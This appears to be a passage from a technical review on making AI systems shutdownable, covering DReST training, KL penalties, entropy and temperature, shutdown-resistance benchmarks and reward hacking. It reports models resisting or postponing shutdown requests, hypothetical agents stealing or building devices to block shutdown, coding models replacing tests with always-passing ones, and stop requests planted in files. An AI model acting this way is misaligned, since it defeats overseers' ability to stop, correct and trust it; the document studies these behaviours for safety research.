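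The default PPO agents trained with an entropy bonus and still had a neutrality of 0.00, which is direct evidence that an ordinary entropy bonus of this size doesn't make an agent's lifetime random. The bonus isn't necessary either, because A2C reached 0.77 without one. But Cullen and colleagues tried only coefficients between 0.015 and 0.025 for PPO and didn't vary the entropy bonus on its own, so we can't tell from the experiment what a much larger bonus would do.

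### Random moves and random lifetimes

A larger entropy bonus would be a poor way to make lifetimes random, because it applies to single actions. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always starts in the same place, its moves determine its trajectory, which determines its length. A quantity can't have more entropy than whatever determines it, so

neutrality ≤ Σₜ E[H(π(·|sₜ))]

with both sides in bits. The randomness of the agent's moves therefore puts an upper limit on its neutrality but guarantees none:

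- An agent that picks evenly among four moves for ten steps, in a room without a button, has 20 bits of action entropy and a neutrality of 0.
- An agent that decides at random whether to press the button and then follows a fixed route has 1 bit of action entropy and a neutrality of 1.
- If pressing the button takes three particular moves in a row and the agent has one try, an agent that picks evenly among four moves presses it once in 64 tries. Its neutrality is 0.12.

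Raising an entropy cost pushes an agent toward random moves, as in the last case, where it also collects few coins.

An entropy reward can make an agent's shutdown time less random, because it favors longer trajectories. Suppose an agent's first move decides whether it gets two more steps or five, with four free moves at each step, no task reward and no discounting. The longer trajectory has three extra steps, each adding an entropy reward of τ log 4, so the agent chooses it with odds of 64 to 1 at any temperature. Its neutrality is only 0.11, even though it chooses uniformly among the four moves at every later step.

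A KL penalty could do better if the reference policy has a random lifetime. Cullen and colleagues list this as an alternative to DReST that they haven't yet tested. Suppose the reference policy presses the button half the time and then collects the best coin. If the rewards are the raw coin values of 2 and 4, an agent with a KL penalty presses the button 88% of the time at τ = 1. If the designer divides each reward by m, as DReST does, the agent presses it half the time at any temperature. Someone would first have to build such a reference policy, perhaps with DReST.

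### Results with a language model

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices. Each prompt offered five combinations of pressing or not pressing the button and collecting one of two coins or neither. They trained on 400 prompts and tested on 1,000 others with higher coin values. They did not use a KL penalty, so the experiment did not test how one would affect neutrality.

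The default model and the DReST model both had a usefulness of 1.00. The default model always pressed the button, so its neutrality was 0.00, while the DReST model's neutrality was 0.97. In one set of 1,000 answers, the DReST model chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose the other three options. It took much longer than the default model to reach full usefulness.

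The DReST model's explanations are a poor guide to its behavior. It answered before giving a reason, and in the examples that Cullen and colleagues print, each reason justified the option it had just picked. In one example, it described the less valuable coin as the optimal choice.

A language model's neutrality also depends on its sampling temperature. Cullen and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1. If a model chooses the short option 56% of the time and the long option 44% of the time at that temperature, and its answer works like a single softmax choice, it would choose the short option 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and every time at 0. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a model more reliable could remove its neutrality.

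In the test closest to real shutdown resistance, the models could influence a human overseer who was going to shut them down. Doing so made a late shutdown more likely and raised the expected number of coins, but it meant fewer coins whether shutdown came early or late. Over 100 prompts, the default model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%.

This is a large reduction, but Thornley's argument predicts that the DReST model should never influence the overseer. With 100 prompts, 47% is indistinguishable from an even split. The model may have carried over a habit of choosing evenly between a short option and a long one, without learning not to give anything up for a later shutdown. One could test this by offering the model two options with the same chances of early and late shutdown, where one gives more reward at both times. If the model splits evenly there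 too, it is choosing out of habit. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether DReST agents follow Thornley's theory when shutdown times are uncertain.

### Lost performance

Thorstad objects that POST agents give up too much performance. In the two-coin example, a default agent collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the default agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 51, and the loss grows without limit as the coin's value rises. He compares a POST agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not having paid. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, since it ignores the benefit of running for longer.

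Thornley's answer is that deployed agents will rarely face a direct choice between lengths. For choices that change only the odds, he derives a further rule from POST and some extra assumptions about rational choice. Between options with the same possible lengths, the agent picks the one with the highest

Σₗ u(X | L = l)

where u(X | L = l) is the expected utility of option X if the trajectory has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum, so the agent behaves as if it can't affect them. It can still invest. Suppose one option earns $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. The first scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

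This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but Thornley concedes that such agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. An early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because stealing pays $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

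Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Developers would need to get POST right the first time, but could correct the agent's other goals later. This is a good reply for mistakes that people can notice and repair, but not for irreversible harm the agent does before anyone stops it.

Hudson, who proposed the corrigibility transformation, raises the related objection that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. In the investment example, the agent scores the options 2 and 3 whatever its chance of still running later, so it would invest even after a command that left it a one-in-a-million chance of continuing. The agent wouldn't give anything up to resist the command, but it might spend its last step starting a project when it should be finishing its work safely.

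Designers can partly fix this by giving some lengths more weight than others, which makes the agent act as if shutdown had whatever fixed probabilities they choose. But weights set in advance don't change when a shutdown command arrives, so Hudson's objection still applies.

A POST agent can still protect itself from ordinary accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so damage from a passing car doesn't count as shutdown. A trash-collecting robot that expects the signal at a fixed time will therefore wait for traffic to clear if crossing right away could break the robot.

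### Remaining ways to resist

Thornley also describes cases where a POST agent might still resist shutdown. For example, it could accidentally block shutdown by building a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several independent ways to shut the agent down would make such an accident unlikely to prevent shutdown.

The case is harder if surviving after resistance is evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent in the earlier example therefore expects 10 paperclips if it resists and gets a late shutdown. With equal weights, allowing shutdown now scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after only a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. This reply is clever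 but speculative, and it would be safer to make resistance worse for the agent in other ways, as he also suggests.

The agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether its next step can earn $3 or nothing. By first building a robot that prevents shutdown only if the toss goes well, the agent raises the share of its long trajectories that are profitable. In Thornley's example, this raises the expected total for a long trajectory from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the total for a short one at $2. If the agent gives long and short trajectories equal weight, it builds the robot if doing so costs less than about $0.42. Overseers could discourage such plans by making them expensive. They would also have a good chance of noticing the plans, since an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down has no reason to pay to hide them.

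## KL penalties and shutdown tests in language models

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reference is usually the model they started from. The penalty helps preserve how the reference model responds when told to stop, whether it almost always stops or often carries on.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a whole response y as a single action. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then becomes

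π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the reference model, r(y) is the reward, β replaces τ as the weight on the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The lower β is, the stronger the evidence.

Korbak and colleagues' reading explains why developers want the KL penalty even when the reward is right. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. They call this distribution collapse, and point to less fluent and more repetitive text in translation, summarization and dialogue. With the penalty, the training target is a whole distribution, so the model keeps much of the reference model's variety.

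### How far a reward can move the response to a shutdown request

The formula also limits how much training can change a model's response to a shutdown request. The limit takes three steps to derive, and it is a consequence of the formula, not a theorem from the paper:

1. Let R be the highest possible reward minus the lowest. Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), so it is at least exp(lowest reward/β).
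2. Dividing by Z, no response can become more than exp(R/β) times likelier than it was under the reference model.
3. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities also changes by at most this factor. The odds of resisting shutdown, added up over every response that resists, therefore rise or fall by at most exp(R/β).

Suppose the reference model resists shutdown 0.1% of the time and R is 1. The worst case is a reward that gives 1 to every response that resists and 0 to every response that complies:

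| β | Largest possible factor | Highest rate of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

The penalty is an effective safeguard at β = 1 but practically useless at β = 0.1. It consists of an entropy bonus and a term that lowers the reward for responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Resisting is 999 times less likely than complying under that model, so this term lowers its reward by an extra β log 999, or about 6.9β. That reduction far exceeds the extra reward of 1 for resisting when β = 1, but it is only 0.69 when β = 0.1, so the model still gains by resisting.

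The same factor limits how much training can improve a bad reference model. Suppose the reference model resists 11.7% of the time, the highest rate in the main ShutdownMod tests. With β = 1 and R = 1, no reward can bring this rate below 4.6% or above 26%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes more generally that a KL penalty forces a tradeoff between expected return and the probability of bad outputs. Developers should therefore fix a model's shutdown behavior before using it as a reference.

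Some common training methods loosen the cap. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the reward gap grows from 1 to about 3, and the factor at β = 1 grows from 2.7 to about 20. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proves that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty leads to a success rate above the reference model's. If ignoring a request to stop helps a model pass, the higher success rate may come partly from ignoring such requests.

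Some developers also replace the reference model with the current model from time to time. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the best policy after i such rounds is the same as after one round with a weight of β/i. Ten rounds at β = 1 allow as much change as one round at β = 0.1, so the highest rate of resistance in the example rises from 0.27% to 96%.

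### How little divergence it takes

Developers can also limit the total KL divergence from the reference model, for instance by stopping training early. If the reference model resists with probability q and the trained model with probability p, the change requires a divergence of at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For q = 0.1%, a given divergence allows the following rates of resistance:

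| Divergence per response (nats) | Highest rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2.8 | 50% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

A divergence of 2.8 nats is easy to miss because it averages less than 0.003 nats per token over a response of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). Shutdown requests are also rare, which can make the average over prompts small. If only one training prompt in a thousand contains such a request, a change from 0.1% to 50% on those prompts adds 0.003 nats to the average over all prompts.

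Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how a model uses the divergence it is allowed. They trained Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Over each 256-token conversation, the model could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time.

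The model used up most of its KL budget in the first few messages, because once a conversation has gone silent, the original model is also likely to continue the silence. The effect was therefore no weaker in longer conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per token.

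Their theoretical argument applies more directly to shutdown. Suppose the reference model is an ideal learner that imitates trusted people. Its training data can't rule out that those people would act strangely in a new situation, so it gives strange actions some probability, especially simple ones. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. They prove that after a simple event with no precedent, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. How close depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, and hardly at all on the amount of training data. The first real attempt to shut a model down could be such an event.

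The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can run, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. Still, a small divergence from the reference model doesn't imply a small divergence from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of those people assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. This would be good for oversight, but they had no practical way to build it.

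Image generation provides evidence that reinforcement learning makes rare outputs common. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares an image model before and after reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. The trained model succeeded on 20 prompts that the original had failed 128 times in a row. Given 1,024 attempts per prompt, the original succeeded on half of them. By analogy, a reference model could pass a hundred shutdown tests and still have a small chance of resisting shutdown, which later training could make common.

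### Do KL penalties prevent the exploitation of faulty rewards?

Developers use the KL penalty mainly because their rewards are imperfect. A model that moves too far from the reference model may find responses that score well but are bad, which researchers call reward hacking. This matters for corrigibility because, if the reward depends on finishing tasks but not on stopping when told to, the model can score well by disobeying an instruction to stop.

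Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The trick is to produce a response with an enormous score very occasionally. Suppose a policy wants to raise its average reward by at least 10. It can do so by exceeding a reward of 1,000 in 1% of responses, or a reward of a million in 0.001% of them. The table gives the divergence this takes if the reference model's chance of exceeding a reward t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed):

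| Reward to exceed | Share of responses | Heavy tail (nats) | Light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the extra reward while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small, and the true quality of its responses stays about the same as the reference model's. A light tail prevents this, and so does a bounded reward, since the cap exp(R/β) is then finite.

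Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but a policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while diverging by 13 nats.

They also prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily good responses. But they think independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and it clearly wouldn't hold for a model that scores higher because it ignored a request to stop.

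Experiments on whether the KL penalty reduces ordinary reward hacking have had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it reached 55.5%. It reached 67.8% with their own method, gradient regularization, which favors solutions where small changes to the model barely change the reward. The penalty helped a smaller model much less, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%. When a simple rule replaced the judge, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

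In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty gave no protection against reward hacking. They trained a Llama model against a judge that gave scores from 0 to 9, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Using a stronger judge as the standard of true quality, they found similar reward hacking at every weight. The size of the cap on how much likelier a response can become helps to explain this. With raw scores and β = 0.1, the cap is a factor of exp(90), so even the largest weight hardly limited what the model could learn. Standardizing the scores, as GRPO does, would lower this factor but still leave it very large.

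A weak penalty can still work in another way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models on coding tasks learned to replace the real test with one that always passed. Without regularization, up to 49.8% of responses did this and also contained a wrong solution. A method that uses a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.05 suppressed the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy. The paper suggests that the penalty made cheating rarer during training, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. This protection depends on the model not discovering the behavior, and longer training gives it more chances to do so.

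Stopping training early may work as well as an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a penalty increased the faulty reward achieved at a given divergence but not the true reward. The evidence suggests that a KL penalty often delays reward hacking. It reliably limits the result only if β is large relative to the range of rewards, and then it also limits what the model can learn.

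### Whether reasoning models still train with the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers trained all leading language models with a KL penalty. The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from human preferences, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of that method. Reasoning models, however, do much of their training on problems that a program can check, and developers differ on whether to use the penalty there. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because it didn't improve performance.

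When researchers keep the penalty, they often make it very small. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 to train a language model on mathematics problems. With rewards between 0 and 1, this would let a response become exp(1,000) times more likely, so it gives no guarantee about shutdown. In separate experiments that trained models from scratch, the paper uses a weight of 0.04, but penalizes divergence from a recent copy of the model being trained. Removing that penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were rare. This kind of penalty stabilizes training, but it can't preserve the original model's response to shutdown, because the reference copy is updated as the model trains.

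These examples come from open-weight models and research experiments, so they don't show how companies train their closed models. But a developer shouldn't assume that a reasoning model has stayed close to an earlier, well-tested version. The name of the training method isn't enough to tell, because one would also need to know the KL penalty's weight, the scale of the rewards and how often the reference model changed.

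### Shutdown tests: ShutdownMod

ShutdownMod, from October 2026, is the most extensive recent test. Biyani and colleagues drew its 150 work sessions equally from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding assistant). They placed shutdown requests at ten points in each session and wrote them in six versions: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a canceled task and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up.

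The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature. It failed the test if it postponed, refused or went on with the task. The researchers also ran a smaller version on two of the sources, with 300 tests per model and source, in which the model had no way to check who had sent the request. The table gives the failure rates:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
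|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

Failure rates depend heavily on the setting. Qwen failed more than ten times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. The wording of the request also mattered. Requests citing a canceled task produced the fewest failures in all three settings, while on SWE-chat, Qwen failed 18.2% of the time when given a plain instruction to stop, three times its average there. Even if the tests were independent, a zero in any of the table's first three columns would rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, because each column rests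 on about 3,000 tests per model.

The models' stated reasons suggest that many failures had little to do with avoiding shutdown as such. On Terminal-Bench, models called the request suspicious in 39% of failures, put the task first in 22% and gave no reason in 24%. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 26% of failures and called the request suspicious in 21%. In another 19%, they accepted the request but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. However, doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures, because 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the system had confirmed the signature.

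A model that stops for anyone isn't corrigible in a useful sense either. The researchers hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, and the models should have ignored them. When the models had no way to check signatures, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Qwen never did. A KL penalty would preserve a model's tendency to obey these planted requests as much as its tendency to obey legitimate ones.

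ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Other language models, acting as judges, rated the two benchmarks as almost certainly tests, with average scores above 0.94 out of 1, but were less sure about SWE-chat, at 0.79.

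### Earlier shutdown tests

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism, a behavior ShutdownMod doesn't cover. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

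Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction outranked all others cut its resistance to 2%. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. He concludes that the results give little support to fears of catastrophe, since they concern one harmless task and the persistent resistance came mainly from one model.

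His criticism is fair about catastrophe, but the experiment shows that models can learn to put finishing a task ahead of a shutdown that nobody told them to accept. Reinforcement learning on task completion could well produce this behavior, and a KL penalty would counteract it only if the reference model behaved better. The experiment tests neither claim.

Older research looked at what models say they prefer. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, summarizes a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Of these studies, the 2023 study comes closest to measuring the effect of moving away from a reference model, because more training usually means more divergence. But more training also means more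 influence from the reward, so the comparison can't separate the two. A stated preference also may not predict what a model does when it has a task and tools.

None of these tests varies the KL weight, an entropy bonus or the sampling temperature. The DReST experiment with a language model changed the reward and left out the KL penalty. Comparing different companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of regularization either, because the models also differ in their data, size, rewards and much else. So there are still only theoretical arguments about how regularization affects shutdown behavior in language models.

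### Why sampling temperature is different

A user or developer chooses the sampling temperature after training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Changing T leaves the model's weights the same, so it creates no new incentive to avoid or accept shutdown.

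Raising β in training and raising T afterwards both make a model less single-minded, but they pull it in different directions. A high β pulls it toward the reference model, and a high T pulls it toward choosing every token equally often. Take the earlier example, in which the reference model resists 0.1% of the time and the reward favors resisting by 1, and treat the response as a single choice:

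| β in training | T when sampling | Rate of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 82% |

Doubling β would have prevented most of the resistance, but doubling T afterwards barely reduces it. A higher T also makes a well-behaved model resist more often. A model that resists 0.1% of the time at T = 1 would resist 3% of the time at T = 2, whereas a higher β would have kept it near the reference model's rate.

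Sampling also works on one token at a time, so it can change behavior in ways that no formula for a single choice captures. Suppose a model's first token commits it either to complying, with 40% probability, or to carrying on with the task, with 60% probability. It can phrase compliance in only one way, but it can phrase carrying on in ten equally likely ways. The most probable response is then to comply, at 40% against 6% for each of the others. But at a temperature of 0 the program picks the most likely first token, so the model always carries on. A temperature of 0.5 would make the model comply 82% of the time if it were applied to whole responses, but only 31% of the time when applied token by token.

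Biyani and colleagues requested a sampling temperature of 1 on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench but set no common value on SWE-chat, so sampling could explain some of the difference between those settings. When the answer is a single token, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Davaripour did with a small Qwen model that chose between stopping and continuing in written scenarios. Researchers can use the probabilities to calculate the expected rate at any temperature and to detect rare responses that a few hundred samples would miss.

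For longer responses, the most useful experiment would train copies of one model with the same reward but different KL weights, then run ShutdownMod on each copy and on the reference model at several sampling temperatures. If the cap describes real training, copies with a high KL weight should stay close to the reference model's failure rate, whether that rate is low or high. Copies with a low weight should follow the reward, so the experiment would need to be run once with a reward that favors stopping on request and once with a reward that favors finishing the task.

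## Whether a more random policy is easier to correct by further training

If tests show that a model resists shutdown, its developers will probably retrain it. Randomness can help them, because a model has to try the right response before reinforcement learning can reinforce it. But randomness also preserves some of the old behavior after retraining. And a model that is easy to retrain might still try to prevent retraining if it had the chance.

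### Why a rare response is hard to reinforce

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO sample responses from the current policy and make the better ones more likely. Suppose developers want a model to stop on request, but the probability that it does is one in a million. The chance that it stops at least once in 100,000 samples is only about 10%. If it never stops, training has no example of stopping to reinforce. If the probability were one in a thousand, the model would almost certainly stop at least once in the same number of samples.

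Rare responses would be slow to learn even if training could average over every possible response exactly. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for a softmax policy that makes a single choice. The policy holds a number θ(a), called a logit, for each action, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Each training step changes the logit by

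Δθ(a) = η π(a) (r(a) − average reward)

where η is the learning rate. The factor π(a) means that a rare action's logit barely moves, however good the action is. The table applies this to a choice between a desired response with reward 1 and an unwanted one with reward 0, at η = 1:

| Starting probability of the desired response | Chance it appears in 100,000 samples | First change in its logit | Steps to reach 50% |
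|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 0.09 | 8 |
| 0.1% | over 99.99% | 0.001 | about 510 |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 0.000001 | about 500,000 |

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for softmax policies, the size of the gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore hardly changes, whatever the new reward is.

High entropy doesn't guarantee fast correction, though. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses the worst one 94% of the time. If the best action starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. Swapping those two probabilities doesn't change the entropy, but the policy then first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

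Entropy regularization works better at preventing this problem than at fixing it. Adding an entropy bonus late doesn't help much, because the bonus's effect on an action's logit is also multiplied by the action's probability. In the one-in-a-million case, a bonus with τ = 0.1 raises the logit's first change from 1 millionth to only 2.4 millionths.

Developers can also change the update rule. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) proposes a method that gives less weight to rare actions that do worse than average, because these make a mediocre favorite look good by comparison. This method escapes the bad start above much faster. But the bound on its escape time still grows as actions other than the current favorite become less likely, so the method needs some randomness.

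Another option is to write the desired response and train the model to imitate it. The response's logit then changes in proportion to 1 − π(a), which is largest when the response is rare. This is probably the better method for a simple behavior such as stopping on request, but it is harder to use when nobody can write out the right behavior, as in a long task with many tools.

### How much entropy language models lose

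Reinforcement learning usually makes language models much less random. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy consistently fell sharply early in training unless they did something to preserve it. They fitted the relationship

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is the model's test score, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants. On this formula, the score can't rise above b − a, which it reaches when the entropy is gone. According to a summary of the paper, the experiments covered eleven models, and the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, used up 73% of the entropy and brought 76% of the improvement. The entropy falls because the responses that earn high rewards are mostly ones the model already favors, so training makes them more likely still.

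Later work contradicts the formula's implication that models must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on a competition test kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus.

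Implementation details also cause some of the drop in entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while a method that used each batch of samples for only one update lost much less. They also found that a common 16-bit number format causes rounding errors that lower entropy. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise format, entropy under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

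### What the loss does to later training

Petrenko and colleagues ran the closest available test of whether entropy makes a model easier to retrain. They trained Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve using apps through code, and also trained it in the opposite order. On average over three runs, models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did significantly worse on the second task than models trained with entropy-preserving methods.

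This is good evidence that preserving entropy helps a model learn something new. It is weaker evidence about correction, because the second task didn't require the model to unlearn the first. Each model's training method also seems to have stayed the same in the second stage, so the difference in results may come partly from the method and not only from the starting entropy.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied how long the models had imitated worked examples beforehand. They measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a programming problem succeeded, at its best point during reinforcement learning:

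| Model | Passes through the examples | Entropy before (nats) | Single-attempt success before | Best ten-attempt success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15% | 81% |
| Qwen 3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41% | 89% |

More imitation training made Qwen better at first but much worse after reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek lost over half its entropy without harm. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to how often each model succeeds. GRPO provides no training signal when all eight responses in a group earn the same reward, which happens in most groups once the success rate falls below 8.3%. The most heavily trained Qwen model's success rate fell to 2% during reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's stayed far above the threshold. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*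 (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient nearly vanishes when a model's responses to a prompt earn almost equal rewards. Entropy therefore matters mainly because it can keep the right response likely enough to be sampled.

Imitation can fix a rare behavior directly, but Aphale and Liu's results suggest that too much imitation can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant often makes a model's behavior less varied. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models from before and after this training. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B never solved in 128 attempts rose from 12.4% to 44.0%, while the share it always solved rose from 0% to 26.0%. Across three benchmarks, models gained less from repeated attempts after the training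 in 36 of 42 cases. If a safety behavior is among the things a model never does, reinforcement learning will have little to reinforce.

### Which remedies work

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to tune for language models. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that small bonuses have little effect and large ones make entropy grow rapidly. According to Shen, this happens because a language model chooses among a huge number of tokens at each step, nearly all of them wrong, and the bonus makes all the unlikely ones more likely. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse with longer responses. Even a well-chosen bonus may bring only a small gain. In *TGRL* (2026), one raised the average score on six benchmarks from 67.0 to 67.8.

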